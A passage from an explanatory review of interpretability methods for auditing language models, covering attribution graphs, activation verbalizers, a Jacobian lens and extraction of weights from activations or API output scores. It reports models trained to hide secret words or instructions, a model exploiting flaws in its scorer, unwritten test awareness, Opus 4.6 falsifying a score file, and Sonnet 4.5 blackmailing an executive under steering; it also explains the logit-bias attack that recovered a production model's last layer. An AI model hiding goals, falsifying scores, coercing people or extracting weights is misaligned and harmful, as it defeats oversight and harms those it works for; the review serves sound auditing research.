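Because the attention shares are held fixed, the graph for "cabinet" could show that information about a plural noun came from "keys", but not why the attention head selected "keys" rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Another case involved a disguised request for malware, the kind of prompt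 an auditor would have particular reason to examine. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### How much of the model the diagrams capture

When Ameisen and colleagues tested an uncorrected replacement model for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model they also studied, where the transcoder left 21.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 11.5% in the research model, despite using more features per token. Anthropic's researchers judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew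 their published examples from these successes.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives a figure of about 50% for full replacement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 98.7%, for a model with 0.6 billion weights. That figure covers only prompts designed for the study, so it doesn't show that replacement models now work this well on general text.

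In other recent work, researchers report how much of an attribution graph runs through features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence, traced backwards from the output, that reaches the prompt without passing through an error node. Suppose "are" gets 80% of its input from "plural subject" and 20% from errors, and "plural subject" gets 75% from "plural noun", which depends only on the token "keys". The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Completeness averages each node's share of non-error input, weighted by the node's influence, and would be above 0.8 here. Completeness is more forgiving because earlier steps in a chain still count when there is an error late in the chain.

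*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. For the larger Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features are active. Their own method allots 360 active features per token to the whole model, and their division among the layers is learned during training.

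| How features are chosen | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for active features | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Equal number in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared across a batch of text | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Budget shared across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even the best of these leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained on average, and the share varies widely between layers. With equal numbers of features, it was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. The new method lowered it in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues found that more abstract features tend to appear in the middle layers. If that holds for Qwen3-8B, the summary leaves out the most in the layers an auditor would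 most want to examine.

Larger summaries explain more of the model's internals, but the improvement is slow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of available features reduced the unexplained share by about 11%, and doubling the number active at once reduced it by about 9%. If the first trend continued well beyond the range they tested, halving the unexplained share would take roughly 76 times as many available features.

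### Three tests that can disagree

Reconstruction error measures how closely a summary preserves the activations. A replacement test substitutes the reconstruction for the original activations and measures how much the model's output changes. An intervention test changes something inside the model and checks whether the summary predicted the effect.

The four activations from earlier show how the first two tests can disagree. Keeping only the topic explained 99% of the variance but destroyed the choice of verb, while keeping only the plural entry would preserve that choice and explain just 1%. A replacement can also pass the replacement test and fail under intervention. Suppose the vectors have a third entry that always equals the second. If the model reads the second entry and the replacement reads the third, they agree on all ordinary text. But when a researcher reverses only the second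 entry, the model changes its verb and the replacement doesn't.

In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each feed-forward step and trained a linear map to correct the result. This method had substantially higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but it kept the output probabilities closer to the original model's. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to match the output probabilities.

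Matching the original model's outputs more closely doesn't ensure a better circuit diagram. In a 2025 follow-up involving several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders further so that the replacement model's outputs came closer to the original's, but the attribution graphs' replacement scores did not improve. The scores also did not improve when a change to the transcoders' design lowered reconstruction error. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the method with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. A company that published only one of these measures could make its summary look better than the others would suggest.

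Interventions provide the most direct evidence about mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place while keeping the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

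Across 20 prompts on the research model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. This supports using the graphs to generate hypotheses, but the predictions became much less accurate over longer distances. One layer after a change, the corrected replacement model and the original responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew over later layers. Larger transcoders were worse at predicting the size of the effects. In their case studies, the researchers also tended to try changes over several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect, so those successes are less demanding tests.

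A diagram can become easier to read by leaving out steps the model takes. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide a real process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

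Lindsey and colleagues raise a related concern about arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features resembling entries in a lookup table. Each graph also covers only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare many graphs to infer how the model adds in general.

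Feature lists can also change when researchers repeat the training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using different random starting values. When each transcoder had about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activity. Two auditors could therefore use the same method on the same model and publish largely different lists. About half of the recurring features corresponded closely to individual neurons. Neuron-like features can matter to a model's behaviour. In a Llama model, removing the contributions of those involved in arithmetic reduced its accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

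In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that explanations produced after training will always mix the model's behaviour with the explanatory tool's errors. Yang proposes building models that pass through human-readable checkpoints as they compute. Most existing systems of this kind handle only narrow tasks, and the proposal wouldn't help with models already in use.

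### What a short explanation can prove

Unlike tests on sample prompts, a mathematical proof can cover every input, at least for a small model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The longest kind of proof runs the model on every possible list and counts the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 16.8 million runs (64⁴). A shorter proof uses an explanation of the mechanism, for example that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

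A simplified version of the argument shows what the shorter proof gives up. Let f_j(x) be the model's logit for answer j on input x, and g_j(x) the logit that the explanation predicts. Suppose someone can prove that the two never differ by more than ε:

|f_j(x) − g_j(x)| ≤ ε for every answer j and input x

Let m(x) be the explanation's margin, its logit for the correct answer c minus its highest logit for any wrong answer. In the worst case, the model's logit for c is lower than predicted by ε and its logit for a wrong answer is higher by ε, so

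f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≥ m(x) − 2ε for every wrong answer j

The model must therefore be right whenever the margin m(x) is greater than 2ε, so its accuracy is at least the share of inputs where this holds. Suppose the margin is 1 on 10% of inputs, 3 on 30% and 6 on 60%. A detailed explanation with ε = 0.4 guarantees 100% accuracy. A shorter explanation of the same model guarantees only 90% if it leaves out enough to raise ε to 1, and 60% if ε rises to 2.

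The bound can loosen quickly because a short proof must allow for the worst case in whatever it omits. If an explanation leaves out 100 small effects of size 0.1 with random signs, they mostly cancel and typically sum to about 1. Unless the proof accounts for how they combine, its bound must allow for a sum of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors with no apparent structure as a main obstacle to short proofs. They compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points and found that a more faithful understanding of the mechanism gave tighter bounds, so a good explanation can offset some of the looseness that comes from shortening a proof.

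These proofs also require the weights, because someone has to calculate how far the model can depart from the explanation. A company could publish g and keep f secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's value for ε.

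## How faithful are plain-language descriptions of internal states?

A verbalizer takes activations as input, much as an ordinary language model takes text, and describes them in a paragraph that anyone can read without the practice needed for feature lists or circuit diagrams. If it reports a plural subject at "cabinet", the report is informative about the model only if the verbalizer found the plural in the vector, rather than guessing it or deducing it after working out that the sentence began with "keys".

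### How verbalizers learn to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to examine. They first run the target model on a prompt and save activation vectors from one layer. The oracle then gets a prompt of its own, containing the layer's number, one placeholder token for each saved vector, and a question. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software alters its internal vector at each placeholder:

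h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector and v is the saved one. The formula rescales v to the length of h but keeps its direction. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the software adds a vector of length 10. When the researchers replaced h outright, the vectors at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training.

Nobody has known correct descriptions of activations to train on, so Karvonen and colleagues used questions they could answer from the text that produced the activations. In 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle has to predict the words before or after the saved tokens. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a film review is positive, and 64,000 are about instructions the target model had received. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

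In a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from only that list and a question. The pair trains first on large amounts of unstructured data and then on questions. It can detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hints that a model uses secretly. People can also check the decoder's answers against the list. If the list contains only "furniture" and the decoder answers that the subject is plural, the decoder must be guessing. But, as with a sparse autoencoder, the list can omit concepts or have misleading labels.

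Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which the company announced in May 2026, can learn without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation vector h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average squared error:

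L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient steps. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words: it writes descriptions, and training makes those that led to good reconstructions more likely.

Without preparation, copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both models on examples. To make these, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. Training on these descriptions gave a fraction of variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Opus were leading and introduced unknown biases. If a description sounds like a report of someone's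 thoughts, that is partly because the verbalizer learned from examples written in that style.

### Twenty models with a secret word

To test an oracle, researchers need a fact that they know, that the target model has learned, and that doesn't appear in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B from an earlier study by Cywiński and others. Each copy had learned to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never says it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations. Most of the training data was ordinary chat, to make the secret less conspicuous in the activations.

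The researchers gave each copy a prompt such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and the copy declined to reveal it. They then passed the activations from the prompt to the oracle and asked it for the secret word. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had not been taught a secret word.

In the first test, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked at internals. That method was based on the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the final output matrix to see which tokens score highest. In the second test, a Llama model with 70 billion weights followed coded instructions that it would not disclose. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, against 52% for the best internal method. In the third test, models had learned to assume that the user was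 a man or a woman and to deny knowing which. The oracle correctly identified the assumed gender about 97% of the time.

Simple prompting was also competitive. Cywiński and others had got good results without using the model's internals, by having the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests. On the third, an outsider with no access to activations would have done better.

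The 21% also depends on which activations the oracle is given. It received activations from the whole prompt, but on this test it did noticeably better with just one vector, from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For an oracle trained only on questions about instructions, switching to that vector raised success from 4.4% to 21.6%. On the other tests, the whole prompt generally worked better. Karvonen and colleagues could compare the options because they knew the secrets, but an auditor would have to choose without knowing them.

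### Does the verbalizer read the model or the prompt?

A verbalizer that only repeats the prompt is of little use to a person who wants to know what a model does with it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model is given the text "United States" and the verbalizer, when asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The verbalizer may have found the dollar in the target's activations, or it may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training. In the second case, it would give the same answer even if the target had no information about currencies.

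Li and colleagues began with six question sets, on subjects such as currencies, foods and athletes, that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the prompt and the question as plain text, with no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
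|---|---|---|
| Activations, after training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The prompt as text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, using the text alone matched or beat the verbalizers. The trained Llama verbalizer did better on questions about athletes and worse on one about food, but its extra training could explain these differences as easily as anything in the activations.

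Next, the researchers checked whether a verbalizer could recover the prompt text from the activations. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations it had produced, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. Llama again averaged 0.64 across the six sets. The activations therefore contain enough of the prompt that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering the question itself.

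Neither result proves that verbalizers work this way; they show only that these questions can't rule it out. In a more damaging experiment, Li and colleagues set up cases in which the verbalizer and the target had different knowledge. The verbalizers could describe what the target had added to the prompt only when the two had similar knowledge. When the verbalizer had knowledge that the target lacked, it generated made-up answers from that knowledge and presented them as readings of the target. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the target has dangerous knowledge that only the verbalizer has.

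### What the secret word and the rebuilt vector establish

The secret-word test avoids this problem. The word does not appear in the prompt, and the oracle never learned it as a secret, so the oracle would only occasionally produce it by repeating the text or drawing on general knowledge. Its 21% success rate across 20 different words means the oracle gets at least some information from the activations.

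Karvonen and colleagues also adapted a harder test that Li's group had designed. They invented 100 people, taught models six facts about each one, such as a favourite sport, and then showed the models only a sentence giving the person's name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. The way the models learned the facts may partly explain the low scores. The models could answer more than 80% of direct questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts in a stable form that an oracle could find. These tests show that oracles can recover facts a model has learned, but an auditor still can't tell from a single answer whether it is correct.

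The text from a natural language autoencoder has to contain enough information to rebuild the vector. This rules out empty descriptions, but it doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues' objection. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's early and middle layers, so if the verbalizer copied out the prompt, the reconstructor could process it as the target did and arrive at nearly the same vector. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that the text reveals anything beyond the input.

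Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this risk. Their descriptions sometimes quote the prompt verbatim, but they cannot reproduce a whole training text because those texts are longer than the 500 tokens a description is allowed. The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely reduced the variance explained, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

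The descriptions often make false statements about the prompt, and the rate of these errors didn't fall during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such an error can help reconstruction, because the wrong chronicle still indicates that the subject is Korean history. Deleting true statements harmed the rebuilt vector most, but deleting false but related statements did more harm than deleting false and unrelated ones. Statements were more often right when they described broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing at only one. Anyone with the prompt can catch these mistakes, but no similar check exists for statements about the model's plans or suspicions.

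Researchers can test some of those statements by intervening. One prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a scoring rule that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at a single token, Opus gave odd numbers more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it seems to have changed how the model represented the rule rather than pushing the model towards a particular answer. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. Small changes to the prompt altered the result of the number experiment, which didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

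The 16% figure for unwritten test awareness, mentioned earlier, also comes from this method. Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of a coding test and counted the transcript if even one description referred to being tested. With 50 chances per transcript, an error rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts by accident. But the method flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude, so random errors probably explain little of the 16%.

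It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer recognises a test from the prompt when the target has not. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower measured awareness, but the same would happen if the verbalizer were merely describing the prompt. Steering provides better evidence, because measured awareness rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the activations and kept the prompt the same. They use the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

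The method also helped in a full audit described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An automated auditor investigated a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without the model's training data, the auditor identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions, and in under 3% with other tools. The result depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive that connected them. The verbalizer was also a copy of the trained model, so it had learned about the flaws too. That suits a company auditing its own system, but makes it difficult to tell how much of the answer came from the activations and how much from the verbalizer's own weights.

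### Does an oracle's confidence track its accuracy?

If verbalizers are often wrong, users need a way to tell which answers to trust. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often answered with little basis.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested five ways of adding a score. They repeated the secret-word game with four oracles, using 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, or 6,000 trials for each method and oracle. The oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The methods were:

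- Stated confidence. The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.
- Labels. The software compares the probabilities the oracle gives to five replies, from "very low" to "very high".
- Answer probability. The software multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- Agreement. The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the share of the commonest answer is the score. If 15 answers are "moon", the score is 75%.
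- Forced choice. The software scores all 20 possible words and rescales the results to add up to one.

The oracle's written confidence was useless on all four. One oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. On the largest Qwen model, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers. The labels recovered some useful information, which suggests that the oracle's output probabilities contain information that its written number lacks.

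Forced choice was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also improved accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it in some cases, because it kept generic words like "secret" from displacing the real answer. But it requires a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem usually won't have. For free-text answers, agreement was the best calibrated. The researchers needed only five known secrets to tune it, but for a new model, someone has to plant those secrets by fine-tuning copies.

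Agreement also measures consistency rather than truth. An oracle that repeatedly drew the same wrong answer from its own knowledge would score highly. The secret-word game mostly prevents this, so calibration in that game may not carry over to questions such as whether a model intends to deceive. On safety questions, it can be hard even to tell whether an answer is correct. Torrielli and colleagues cite Jakkli and others, who found about half of an oracle's free-text answers too generic to check.

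### Reading words without a second language model

Another way to avoid invented explanations is to interpret activations without having a model write the explanation. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), uses a fixed calculation to turn an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later.

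A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case of each number in the model's final vector with respect to each number in an earlier one. If an entry is 2, adding 0.1 to the earlier number adds about 0.2 to the final one. The researchers calculate this table for the current token and later ones across 1,000 prompts, then take the average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

The average removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves the general tendency of a vector in layer ℓ to make the model say certain words. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the model's usual output step:

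lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the model's output matrix. The logit lens skips J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents information in the same format, which is why it gives unintelligible results in earlier layers.

The evidence that the model uses these words comes from swapping them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider", though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. A single swap of "France" for "China" changes the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. A verbalizer's guess could not produce these effects, because the researchers edit the model directly.

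However, the lens covers only a small part of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the patterns it reads hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of that activity. When they removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning nearly disappeared. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued in Spanish. Someone relying on the lens would have been wrong about which language the model was about to write. The basic version also reads only concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

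A list of words also leaves the reader to infer how the words relate. In a test of Opus 4.6, the model falsified a score file while the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the false data convincing, but the word alone isn't enough to establish that. Here too, interventions give firmer evidence. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet never blackmailed the executive in the unaltered scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed those patterns and related ones.

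### Do models explain themselves better than others do?

Most of these verbalizers begin as copies of the model they describe, and there is some evidence that this helps. Karvonen and colleagues cite *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which trained models to describe their own features and to predict the effect of replacing some of their activations. Models explained their own computations better than other models could.

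Li and colleagues found a much larger gap when the verbalizer came from a different model family. A Llama verbalizer reading Llama's activations was right on 41% to 84% of questions, depending on the subject, while a Ministral verbalizer trained on the same activations was right on 0% to 20%. Much of this gap may come from difficulty with the format of the activations, rather than from models having special insight into themselves. Verbalizing works better between closely related models. Karvonen's oracles worked on fine-tuned versions of their original models without further training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of Claude, though they did not study it carefully.

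Verbalizers work better when they are copies of the target model, which makes the objection about privileged information harder to answer. A copy shares nearly all the target's knowledge, so it can often give the right answer without using the activations, and its mistakes are likely to be ones the target would also make. A verbalizer from another model family would give a more independent reading, but so far such verbalizers barely work.

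Only the company can therefore build the best verbalizer for a closed model, since making a copy of the model requires its weights. The method also takes a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which parts to describe. If the company chooses, an outsider who receives the descriptions can't tell what the omitted ones would have contained.

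## Can weights be rebuilt from activations, gradients or output scores?

If a company released all the activations, it could not choose which ones outsiders saw, but it might also be giving away the weights. For a single linear layer, it would be giving them away, which can be shown with a short calculation by hand.

### Solving for one layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce y = Wx. Suppose someone records as many inputs as each input has entries, along with the matching outputs. Writing the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y gives

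Y = WX

If no input is a weighted sum of the others, X has an inverse. Multiplying both sides by it on the right gives

W = YX⁻¹

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights are the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The input (1, 1) produces the output (3, 2), and the input (1, 2) produces (4, 5). An outsider who has only these four vectors can write, with semicolons separating the rows,

X = [1 1; 1 2], Y = [3 4; 2 5], X⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1]

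and then multiply:

YX⁻¹ = [3·2 − 4·1, −3·1 + 4·1; 2·2 − 5·1, −2·1 + 5·1] = [2 1; −1 3]

These are the layer's weights. Recovering them this way requires linearly independent inputs. If the second input had been (2, 2), its output would have been (6, 4), twice the first output. The outsider would then know only that the entries in the first row of W sum to 3 and those in the second sum to 2, which is true of infinitely many matrices.

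In the earlier example, where the model's vectors have 8,192 numbers, any matrix with inputs of that length could be calculated from 8,192 tokens with independent inputs. The second feed-forward matrix has inputs four times as long, so calculating it would require 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words. A complete record of every matrix's inputs and outputs for a text of that length could therefore reveal nearly all the weights. The embedding matrix requires no calculation, because the vector x₀ at the bottom of the residual stream is one of its rows.

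### Nonlinear steps, missing records and noise

Most recordings are incomplete. Researchers often save only the residual stream, which leaves out the values inside each layer. If a recording includes the values immediately before and after the nonlinear function in a feed-forward step, an attacker can solve linear equations for each weight matrix separately. With only the step's input and final output, the equations are no longer linear in the weights.

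Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, show that an attacker can still solve them under favourable conditions. They studied the gated feed-forward step found in many current language models:

f(x) = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shi and Fu chose the inputs and saw the outputs, but none of the values in between. They first moved the input slightly in several directions and measured how the output curved. The curvature reveals the line along which each row of W_g lies, but not which way the row points along it. To settle that, they compared the outputs for x and −x:

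E(x) = (f(x) + f(−x)) / 2 and O(x) = (f(x) − f(−x)) / 2

Reversing a row of W_g leaves its contribution to O unchanged but flips the sign of its contribution to E. The researchers could therefore fit the sizes of the weights to O and then read the directions from E.

When parts of six layers of a Qwen model were run in high-precision arithmetic, the rebuilt steps had median output errors below 0.001%. Four tests with coarser arithmetic had median errors between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no test recovered every stored weight exactly. Rounding hurts this method because it relies on small differences between nearly equal outputs. The high-precision tests moved inputs by about 0.003, but a common 16-bit format can represent numbers just above 1 only in steps of about 0.008.

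Shi and Fu fed arbitrary vectors directly into one isolated step. Someone who sends text to a model can't choose the vectors that reach its fortieth layer. Shi and Fu say working out a step's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

There are similar results for attention, so far mostly in theory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives what it describes as the first guarantees that the weights of a single attention head can be recovered using chosen inputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this to several heads and, under further conditions, to a one-layer transformer. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) comes closest to the case of an auditor who has activations. It argues that an observer who sees every layer's complete outputs can generally identify a stack of attention layers from a fixed set of inputs.

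A layer adds the contributions of its heads together, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that nobody can recover one head's contribution from the sum alone. For example, if two heads add up to 8, they may have contributed 3 and 5 or 6 and 2. With 64 heads of 128 numbers each, 63 × 128, or 8,064, numbers per token are missing. Leaving individual contributions out of the records therefore hides some information, but it protects the weights less than it seems to. The heads' weights stay the same while the inputs change, so an attacker can combine many sums to learn more than any one sum reveals.

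Depth limits some methods more than others. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to gradients, hidden activations and some of the target's own parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons when the activation function shrank negative values, and none when it set them to zero. The researchers also caution that a copy can match a network's predictions without having the same weights.

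Noise in the recordings causes the largest errors in the recovered weights when the inputs are nearly dependent. Suppose the two inputs in the small example were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). An error of 0.01 in one recorded output would shift two of the recovered weights by 1. But an attacker with more tokens than unknowns can choose the W that best fits them all. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and using four times as many tokens roughly halves the error in W. Rounding can also help the attacker if the stored weights themselves are rounded. If they can only take values 0.1 apart, any estimate that is off by less than 0.05 rounds to the exact value.

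### Why output scores leak the last layer

A model's last step is itself a linear layer, and many companies have let customers see what comes out of it. With h for the final vector, of length d, and W for the output matrix, which has one row per token, the scores are

z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than d. In a small example with d = 2 and three tokens, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third score is always the sum of the first two. Every list of scores has three entries, but all the lists lie in a plane. An outsider who collected a few lists would notice that each new one was a combination of two earlier ones, and could conclude that d is 2.

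The same limit also applies at full size, so in a model with d = 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the score vectors span at most 8,192 dimensions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this limit in an attack that estimates d. They collected score vectors from many prompts as the columns of a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the unseen final vectors. The number of independent columns in Q can't exceed d, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals d. Rounding blurs the count slightly, so they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the score vectors vary along each independent direction. The estimate was exact or off by one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757, because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

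The calculation also yields W, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. No method based on outputs can remove this ambiguity completely, because rotating all the model's internal vectors and adjusting the weights to match would leave every output the same.

Companies did not return complete score vectors, but that turned out to be a small obstacle. OpenAI's service gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five next to a reference token R. If the service reports log-probabilities y_i and y_R, then

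z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

because the softmax total cancels, as it did in the log-odds. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the whole vector, four tokens at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on models available in January 2024. They recovered the last layer of ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12, and found that the models' vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. Finding the vector size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000. They did not extract that layer, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the vector size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimated vector size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

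OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Google also changed its service. Finlayson and his co-authors would have preferred companies to treat the leak as a feature, since customers could use it to check which model they were getting and whether the company had changed it. The loss to the company was modest. In the example with d = 8,192 and 100,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 800 million weights, a little over 1% of the total.

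The 2024 attack also helps to show how much a company can safely return to researchers. The attack requires at least d scores for the same prompt, so a service that returned the probabilities of only two chosen words per prompt would not reveal even the model's width. The company would have to enforce this limit across accounts, because attackers could pool their queries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the complete probabilities determine the final vector h up to a linear transformation, so a company that returns them all is already disclosing one layer's activations.

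### Attacks since 2024

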